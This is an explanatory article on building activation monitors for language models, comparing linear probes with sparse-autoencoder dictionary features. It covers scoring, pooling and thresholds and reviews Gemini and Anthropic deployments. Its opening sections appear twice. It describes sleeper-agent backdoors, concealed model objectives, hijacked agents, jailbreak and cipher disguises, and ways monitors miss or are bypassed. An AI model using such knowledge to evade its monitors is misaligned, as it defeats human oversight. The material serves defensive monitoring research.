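# Task-specific probes and general dictionary features for monitoring language models

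## Two ways to build a monitor on a model's activations

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that runs alongside a language model while people use it and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, such as a user asking for help breaking into a company's network or the model starting to deceive the person it is working for. Many monitors read text. Others read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, and engineers build these activation monitors in one of two ways. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples of the one thing they want to catch. Or they can first learn a large, general dictionary of patterns in the activations, without any labels, and then pick out the patterns a particular job needs. Researchers disagree about which approach deserves the effort.

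### What there is to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a long list of numbers for it, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each activation is a vector with 4,096 entries. The larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 80,000 activations. Monitors usually use one layer, often near the middle of the stack, and need a pooling rule to combine the values from all the tokens of a text into a single value.

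The simplest reason to read activations is that the monitored model computes them anyway, so the only added expense is the small classifier that reads them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. The team works at Google DeepMind, and its findings shaped the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes save about six orders of magnitude over language-model monitors of comparable accuracy.

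Another reason to monitor activations is that they may hold information missing from the output. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, raises the concern that a model might conceal objectives that diverge from what its user wants, in which case monitoring its outputs alone could be insufficient. There is some evidence that activations help. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, lists properties that earlier researchers have read from activations, including whether a statement is true, whether a response is deceptive, and whether a model with a deliberately planted backdoor is about to misbehave.

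A model's activations are a fixed function of its input. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a monitor with all of that input, and able to apply any decision rule to it, would therefore gain nothing from also seeing the activations. Real monitors are much less powerful. They can benefit from activations because the model has already done a lot of computation to put the text into a form where a very simple classifier can find the property of interest. When an activation monitor outperforms a text monitor, it is fair to conclude that the information was easier to extract from the activations, but the result alone does not reveal a hidden intention.

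### A probe and a dictionary

A linear probe is about the simplest way to read an activation. It has one weight for each number in the activation vector $x$. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score, $w \cdot x + b$. A high score counts as a yes and a low score as a no. The weights come from labelled examples, often a few hundred of them. They pick out one direction in the space of activations, and only movement along that direction changes the score. A person can't tell from the weights alone what the direction represents, but many jobs don't require knowing that. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that check a model's output for harmful content as it streams to the user, where a single flag blocks the rest of the output.

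A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a question. It is a network that learns, from a large stock of activations and no task labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$x \approx b + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_F(x)\,d_F$$

The full set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_F$ is the dictionary. Each direction is a feature, with a strength $f_i(x)$ that is zero on most tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that "sparse" means that few features are active at once, although the activation itself is not sparse. The method relies on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions, and store many more concepts than the activation vector has entries. If that is right, a dictionary can separate an activation into features that people can name.

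In the best-known attempt, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, though the dictionary was trained only on text. A feature monitor takes the strengths of such features as its inputs instead of the raw activation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the weighted sums of features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and a monitor that uses only features may lose the rest, called the reconstruction error.

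### What a good score is worth

Researchers mostly compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of positives from negatives gives 1.

Suppose a monitor gives three harmful texts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless texts the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. This calculation doesn't use a threshold, but anyone who wants an alarm has to choose one. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three harmful texts and flags one of the three harmless ones, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor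 flags, is one third.

In deployment, harmless cases vastly outnumber the others, so a monitor's false-positive rate matters most. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect what they call high-stakes interactions, where the text indicates that significant harm might follow. Their preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. But on the test datasets, at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

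If one conversation in a thousand were a true case, 100,000 conversations would include 100 true cases, and the probe would find 43 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,900, giving 999 false alarms, or about 23 for every true case it found. The AUROC would be the same if true cases made up half of all traffic, because it compares positives with negatives one pair at a time.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

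$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks occurred in 2% of sessions. These detectors read records of the agents' tool calls instead of activations, but the formula applies to scores from either source. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, had already warned biologists that the curves behind AUROC can be misleading when positives are rare.

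Gao shows how badly an activation monitor can fail. In one experiment, a monitor had to predict whether an agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction would carry it out. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. The result is tentative, because Gao had decided in advance that a firm conclusion would need at least 40 such cases.

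## Two ways to build a monitor on a model's activations

A monitor is a system that runs alongside a language model while people use it and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, such as a user asking for help breaking into a company's network or the model starting to deceive the person it is working for. Many monitors read text, while others read the numbers that the model computes to produce its text. Engineers build the second kind in one of two ways. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on labelled examples of the one thing they want to catch. Or they can first learn a large, general catalogue of patterns in the numbers, without any labels, and then select the patterns they need for a particular job. Researchers disagree about which approach is more worth pursuing.

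### What there is to read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for it, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. The larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 80,000 activations. Monitors often use only one layer, near the middle of the stack, and then need a rule for pooling, which means combining the values from all the tokens of a text into one.

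The simplest reason to monitor activations is that the model already computes them, so the only added computation is the small classifier that reads them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the model. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use about a millionth of the compute of medium-sized language-model monitors with comparable accuracy.

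Activations may also contain information that is missing from the output. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, warns that a model might conceal objectives that diverge from what its user wants, so monitoring its outputs alone could be insufficient. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, lists properties that earlier researchers have read from activations, including whether a statement is true, whether a response is deceptive, and whether a model with a deliberately planted backdoor is about to misbehave.

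Activations are a fixed function of what the model has read. Gao (2026) therefore argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor with all of that input and the ability to apply any decision rule to it would gain nothing from also seeing the activations. Real monitors are far more limited. Activations help them because the model has already used a great deal of computation to turn the text into a form in which a very simple classifier can find the property of interest. When an activation monitor beats a text monitor, the fair conclusion is that the information was easier to get from the activations. The result alone does not show that the model has a hidden intention.

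### A probe and a dictionary

A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to read an activation. To score an activation $x$, it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, giving $w \cdot x + b$. A high score counts as a yes and a low score as a no. The weights come from labelled examples, often a few hundred. They define one direction in the space of activations, and only movement along that direction changes the score. A person can't tell from the weights alone what the direction represents, but many uses don't require knowing this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, describes linear probes that check a model's output for harmful content as it streams to the user, where a single flag blocks the rest of the output.

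With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the engineer starts without a question. An SAE is a network that learns, from a large stock of activations and no task labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$x \approx b + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_F(x)\,d_F$$

The directions $d_1, \dots, d_F$ make up the dictionary. Each entry is a feature, with a strength $f_i(x)$ that is zero on most tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that "sparse" refers to how few features are active at once; the activation itself need not be sparse. The method rests on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions and represent many more concepts than the activation vector has entries. If that is right, a dictionary can split an activation vector into features that people can name.

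The best-known attempt is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, though the dictionary was trained only on text. A feature monitor takes as input how strongly each feature is active, instead of the raw activation, and this loses some information. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the weighted sums of features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A monitor that uses only features may miss the remainder, called the reconstruction error.

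### What a good score is worth

Researchers commonly compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

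Suppose a monitor gives three harmful texts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless texts the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a harmful text with a harmless one, and the harmful text scores higher in seven of them. The AUROC is this fraction, 7/9, or 0.78. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold, but raising an alarm does. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three harmful texts and flags one of the three harmless ones, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, is one third.

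In deployment, harmless cases usually far outnumber the others, so the false-positive rate matters most. McKenzie and colleagues built probes for "high-stakes" interactions, where the text indicates that significant harm might follow. Their preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. But on the test datasets, at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

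If, for example, one conversation in a thousand were a true case, 100,000 conversations would contain 100 true cases, and the probe would find 43 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,900, producing 999 false alarms, or about 23 for every true case it found. The AUROC would be the same if true cases made up half of all traffic, because it is calculated by comparing one true case with one other conversation at a time.

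In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks. These detectors read records of the agents' tool calls instead of activations, but the same formula applies to both. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, had already warned that the curves behind AUROC can mislead people when positives are rare.

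In one of Gao's experiments, an activation monitor watched an agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. This result is tentative because Gao had set 40 such cases in advance as the minimum for a firm conclusion. Gao also gives a simpler calculation that applies more widely. If a harmless job gives the monitor ten chances to raise a false alarm, each with a 5% risk, the risk of at least one false alarm during the job is 40%, assuming the chances are independent.

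False alarms are also concentrated in the cases that are hardest to tell apart. Tsatsos trained probes to separate safe from unsafe requests on XSTest, a prompt set that uses the same alarming words in both (killing a Python process, killing a person). The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign.

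The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. If it only sends the conversation to a slower and better monitor, a false alarm wastes a little computation, and McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes for that role. If it interrupts the user, false alarms must be much rarer. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose their thresholds.

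### One question and its reuse

In this literature, a task is one question together with examples labelled yes or no. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a tweet expresses happiness. "Does this prompt ask for help with a cyberattack?" is also a task. A monitor that works only on texts like its examples is of little use, so much of the argument concerns transfer. "Transfer" covers three different things, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

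In transfer across inputs, the question stays the same while the language, format, length or source of the text changes. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on prompts they generated with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The probes still performed well on test data that included medical texts and mental-health material from real settings.

A monitor transfers across behaviours if it was built to catch one kind of behaviour and also catches another. Tsatsos describes a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then do harm. The activation direction that detected one sleeper agent also detected agents with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but it failed across base models.

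That failure arises in transfer across models, when a monitor built on one model is used on another model or a later version. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to chat and reasoning models derived from them. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. Transfer between unrelated models is harder. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that even two models with identical outputs can use different coordinates for their final activations, so weights from one may not work on the other until they are translated. With such a translation, they transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, without any labels for Mistral-7B.

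### Labels for each task, or one shared dictionary

The argument for probes is mainly that they work. Kramár and colleagues found their best probes about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes need labelled examples, but collecting enough of them is perhaps not very expensive. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes with as few as 32 examples from a new setting. Safety teams will most likely have only a handful of verified cases of misbehaviour and plenty of innocent ones. Tyagi studied this situation and found that, with one to ten positive examples, adding many innocent examples generally worked better than training on a balanced set.

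The advantage of a dictionary over probes grows with the number of monitoring tasks, because the same dictionary can be reused. Templeton and colleagues describe dictionary learning as "a one-time cost that produces millions of features". Finding the right feature for a new purpose then takes one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas each new probe could need its own dataset. People can also read the texts that activate a feature to judge what a monitor responds to. For several concepts, the team built probe directions from the same few examples that had led them to a feature, and could not interpret any of those directions. This comparison puts probes at a slight disadvantage, since they normally learn from far more examples, and the team limits the finding to such small samples.

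Templeton and colleagues also reported features for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, scam emails and the development of biological weapons, and these caused much of the excitement. The features also affected behaviour. When the researchers forced the scam-email feature to a high strength, Claude could write a scam email that it would ordinarily have refused to write. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow it to forget on request, and a feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Few people would have thought to collect labels for internal conflict, so the result raised the hope that a dictionary could supply a ready-made monitor for each danger, including dangers that no one had listed.

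Templeton and colleagues warned against this reading. They distinguished knowing about lies from being capable of lying, and both from actually lying. They also wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". The texts that most strongly activate the feature for treacherous turns include complaints about companies that fill a platform with advertisements once they dominate the market, and the feature for biding one's time activates on dialogue about revenge. An alarm based directly on either feature would often go off on harmless text. The researchers also found it hard to measure how often a feature fails to activate on text that matches its description, which a monitor's designer needs to know at least as much as the rate of false alarms.

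Kantamneni and colleagues expected readable dictionary features to help most where labels are scarce, unbalanced or wrong, but found no consistent gain over ordinary methods in any of those conditions. This is serious evidence against using dictionaries to improve accuracy. It leaves open whether people would accept a somewhat less accurate monitor if they could read it.

A dictionary does not remove the need for labels. To find the feature for unsafe code, Templeton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to a small labelled set of secure and vulnerable programs, which is effectively a probe on features. Every monitor also needs an alarm threshold. Gao calculates that setting one with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, plus cases of real harm to test whether the monitor detects them.

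## Training a probe for one task

Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of code. Most of the work is deciding what the probe should catch, finding examples of it, and checking the result on text that resembles real use. If the target or the examples are badly chosen, the probe can score very well on its own test set and still be of little use in deployment.

### Defining the target and finding examples

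An engineer starts by defining a positive example precisely enough that different people would label the same text the same way. This is hard for a concept like "high stakes". McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, along with its confidence, and discarded texts with a rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. Human labels agreed substantially with GPT-4o's, but the team acknowledges that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's own idea of high stakes. They filtered the test texts the same way, which probably made them easier to classify than real traffic, where ambiguous cases are common.

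In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to catch prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They worked from a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted content. The restricted content includes teaching the model a new cipher, presumably because a user could then hide a dangerous request in it.

Real misuse is rare, so teams often generate their examples with a language model. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words. They then asked for pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and for messages that someone in each situation might write, varying the tone, length, style and language. They also removed texts that a word-counting classifier could sort from a few words, such as "trivial".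 This left about 8,000 examples. Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and disguised many of them with ciphers, translation and known jailbreak templates (wordings that get around a model's safety training).

A training set also needs hard negatives, which are harmless examples that look like positives. If all the harmless examples are about unrelated topics, a probe can score well by learning almost any difference between the two groups. For their cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues had security experts curate hard negatives such as a request to explain how hackers broke into Equifax in 2017. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious questions from ordinary instructions and trivia questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. But a naive Bayes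 classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the same comparisons, so the probes' high accuracy is weak evidence that they detect harm.

### Recording the activations

The engineer then runs the language model over every example and saves its activations. The best layer to save has to be found by experiment. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a probe on four fifths of the training data and testing it on the remaining fifth. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of the model's 80 and then slowly declined, and they chose layer 31. Kramár and colleagues simply used the layer halfway through the model.

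Using activations from more layers can improve a probe. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers joined the activations from every layer into one long vector, and their probes got worse as they removed layers. But storing activations from more layers takes more space. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving single-layer activations to disk because it makes testing new probe designs much faster. This can be cheap on a small scale. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

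### Combining the tokens

At the chosen layer, a text of $T$ tokens has activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, which the probe must combine into a single score. Each pooling rule rests on a different assumption about where in the text the signal lies.

| Pooling | Score for the whole text | Where the signal should lie |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $w \cdot x_T + b$ | At the end, after the model has processed everything |
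| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w \cdot x_t + b)$ | Across much of the text |
| Maximum | $\max_t\,(w \cdot x_t + b)$ | In at least one token, anywhere |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t)$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot x_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}$ | In certain tokens that the probe can learn to pick out |

Attention pooling trains two vectors. The vector $q$ determines each token's weight $a_t$, and $v$ determines what the token contributes to the score. The weights add up to 1.

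Last-token pooling consistently performed poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. Cunningham and colleagues tried to improve it by appending a question to each prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The model should then bring the relevant information to the final token, but it has to process the extra text.

Mean pooling can miss a harmful request in a long text. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request each score +4 and every other token scores −1. The mean is +0.25 in a 200-token prompt but −0.98 in a 10,000-token prompt, which is almost what it would be without the request. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that mean pooling usefully gives every token its own score, so an engineer can colour the text by score to see which parts raised the mean.

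Taking the maximum score doesn't dilute the signal, but each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of a million tokens would cause one 63% of the time. A common compromise is to average the scores over short stretches of text and take the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues tried this with windows of 40 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues used an exponential moving average, in which each new value is the average of the current token's score and the previous value.

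Attention pooling performed best on average in McKenzie and colleagues' development tests, but it was only slightly better than mean pooling. None of their texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show which pooling rule to use for much longer inputs.

### Fitting the weights and setting the threshold

The standard way to fit the weights is logistic regression. It turns the score of a pooled activation $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1:

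$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Training then looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. It matters because a probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, and with only a few hundred examples there are usually many weight vectors that separate the training data perfectly. The penalty favours the smallest of them, which tends to work better on new text. Engineers choose its strength $\lambda$ by trying several values. Cunningham and colleagues tried powers of ten and needed a penalty a hundred times stronger for their mean-pooled probes than for their last-token probes. They also applied the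 mean-pooled weights to single tokens, whose activations vary far more than averages do.

Training settings can matter as much as the form of the probe. On a set of academic tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier research reached 0.944 on the same tasks. They attribute the difference to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes.

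A probe that scores a reply as the model writes it needs a different training objective, because the label covers the whole exchange but the probe has to score each token before the rest exists. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability throughout the opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives tokens with higher scores a larger share of the training loss. A low score on the opening then adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds much more. The paper also averages scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one stray token cannot raise an alarm. Removing either change let more attacks through.

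The last step is to choose a threshold using a separate validation set. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. They gave the false-alarm rate on hard negatives, such as questions about the Equifax breach, one twenty-fifth the weight of the rate on everyday requests. Another team could reasonably choose other weights and end up with a different threshold for the same probe.

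The final test should use text from a different source than the training data. Kramár and colleagues took ordinary requests from one Google product for training and from another for testing. Results on familiar data can be misleading. Some of Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers had much higher losses than others on data like their training set, but performed equally well on unfamiliar attacks.

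### Gemini and the problem of long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, long enough for an attacker to hide one harmful request among several code repositories. Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes could find such requests after training almost entirely on short prompts. Their training set had 1,928 short cyberattack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Each probe in the table below has its own threshold, chosen as described above.

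| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within windows, then the maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Mean pooling fails because of the dilution described earlier. Attention pooling has the same problem because its weights must add up to 1. If each of the 50 tokens in an attack gets a thousand times the raw weight of an ordinary token, the attack receives 83% of the total weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, but less than 5% in a prompt of a million.

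Training on long prompts solves this, but their activations don't all fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The team's workarounds raised the training cost 22-fold, so they looked for pooling rules that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

The probe they selected for further experiments first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_t$. It then applies attention pooling separately within every window $W$ of a fixed length and keeps the highest result:

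$$\max_{W}\; \frac{\sum_{t \in W} e^{q \cdot y_t}\,(v \cdot y_t)}{\sum_{t \in W} e^{q \cdot y_t}}$$

The attack now shares attention weight only with nearby tokens, so a million tokens elsewhere in the prompt can't reduce its weight. The full probe uses several pairs of $q$ and $v$, called heads. In a second design, MultiMax, each head takes its highest value over the whole prompt instead of using attention weights, and the probe adds up these values.

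Both designs take a maximum, so they risk more false alarms on long prompts. The selected probe's false-alarm rate on these prompts was 1.2%. A 20-head version of MultiMax missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, too many for a usable monitor.

The team also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 candidates, the search had closed roughly half the gap in test error between ordinary attention pooling and the best possible probe, and had independently produced a design similar to MultiMax. Its final design was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe.

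Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and no method was best on every test set. A maximum over windows can only find evidence concentrated in a single window, but an attack that builds up slowly may never contain an incriminating passage. The team concluded that broad coverage requires varied training data as well as a suitable design. Deliberate attempts to evade detection remained a serious problem for all the probes and prompted language models they tested.

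Prompted language models were slightly more accurate than the selected probe. On the weighted error measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the probe 2.64%. The best results came from combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and Flash decides the cases in between. With Flash handling fewer than one query in ten, the pair made fewer errors than Flash did alone, which is possible because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, however, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving in cost.

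The error rates above come from the research test sets, which cover only cyberattacks and only what users send to the model. The probes Google deployed in Gemini could have quite different rates in live traffic.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Cunningham and colleagues asked how large a separate classifier would have to be to match one that reuses the monitored model's computation. This matters in practice because using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They compared three probes with standalone classifiers of several sizes, all from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They also tested a partly retrained model, which shares its earlier layers with the monitored model but has its own copy of the last layer or layers, retrained to classify prompts.

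The test set had about 4,000 dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, 2,500 prompts from people who had successfully attacked an earlier model, and harmless prompts, many of them borderline. The researchers measured detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, since higher rates would be impractical in production.

| Monitor | Added compute, as a share of the monitored model's | Detection |
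|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean pooling | 0.1%* | Worse than the smallest standalone classifier (0.6%) |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1%* | Between the standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, appended question | 3% | Between the standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | Similar to the standalone classifier costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so the figures with an asterisk are illustrations, not measurements, but the ranking is still informative. The mean and moving-average probes have the same weights and differ only in how they combine the scores of a new prompt, yet the mean probe was worse than every standalone classifier and the moving-average probe was better than two of them. Retraining one layer worked almost as well as retraining the whole model, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further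 improvement.

The team then used the low-compute monitors as a first stage before the fully retrained model. If the first stage uses compute $C_1$ and passes on a share $f$ of harmless prompts to a second stage that uses $C_2$, the total is $C_1 + f C_2$. For example, a moving-average probe uses 0.1% of the monitored model's compute, and the retrained model uses 100%. If the probe passed on 5% of prompts, the total would be 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. In the experiments, the probe and the single retrained layer each cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

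Nobody had tried to attack these monitors, and the successful attackers in the test set had targeted other defences. An attacker who can fool the first stage bypasses the second. The smaller standalone classifiers might also have done better with more training data.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later system that, unlike the earlier work, was tested against attackers. A probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that reads every exchange. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system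 and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight target questions. These results are for the probe and classifier together. In an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier at blocking recorded attacks, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### The work for each new task

Suppose a team has a working probe for cyberattacks and now wants one for financial fraud. The following work is new:

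- writing a definition of fraud and deciding the borderline cases
- finding or generating positive examples and hard negatives, and checking their labels
- running the model over those texts to record its activations
- fitting the weights, and checking that the layer, pooling rule and regularisation still suit the task
- choosing a threshold and testing the probe on text from its intended setting

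The team can keep its code and its method of generating examples. It can also reuse the stored activations of ordinary traffic as negatives, if little of it is fraudulent. Pooling designs seem to carry over too. Kramár and colleagues tested theirs on a dozen academic tasks with a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and the best designs had a median AUROC of about 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. Ordinary attention pooling did as well on these tasks because they don't involve a shift from short to long texts.

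Building a probe takes little machine time. McKenzie and colleagues needed about three hours to generate their 8,000 examples, a few minutes to label each test dataset and at most two hours on one graphics processor to train the probes. Their whole project, including failed experiments, cost about $7,000 in computing. Training sets range from about 3,000 examples for the Gemini probes to 70,000 for the cheap monitors. More data may not help much beyond some point. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used about a quarter of its examples because adding the rest did not improve the probe.

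None of these figures includes the hours people spent on definitions, expert labels and checking. That work is probably the larger expense, and it recurs with every task. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that somebody has to decide in advance which concepts to build probes for, so a risk that nobody thought of will not have one.

### Why the weights do not explain the probe

The engineer now has an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Reading them one by one doesn't help, because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own. If models store concepts as directions, each concept is spread over many entries that also help represent many other concepts.

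The dictionary equation from the previous section shows what the probe's score contains. Replacing the activation with a sum of features gives

$$w \cdot x \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Every active feature whose direction $d_i$ overlaps with $w$ changes the score. Identifying those features from the probe's weights also requires knowing the directions $d_i$ and what they represent, and training a probe provides neither.

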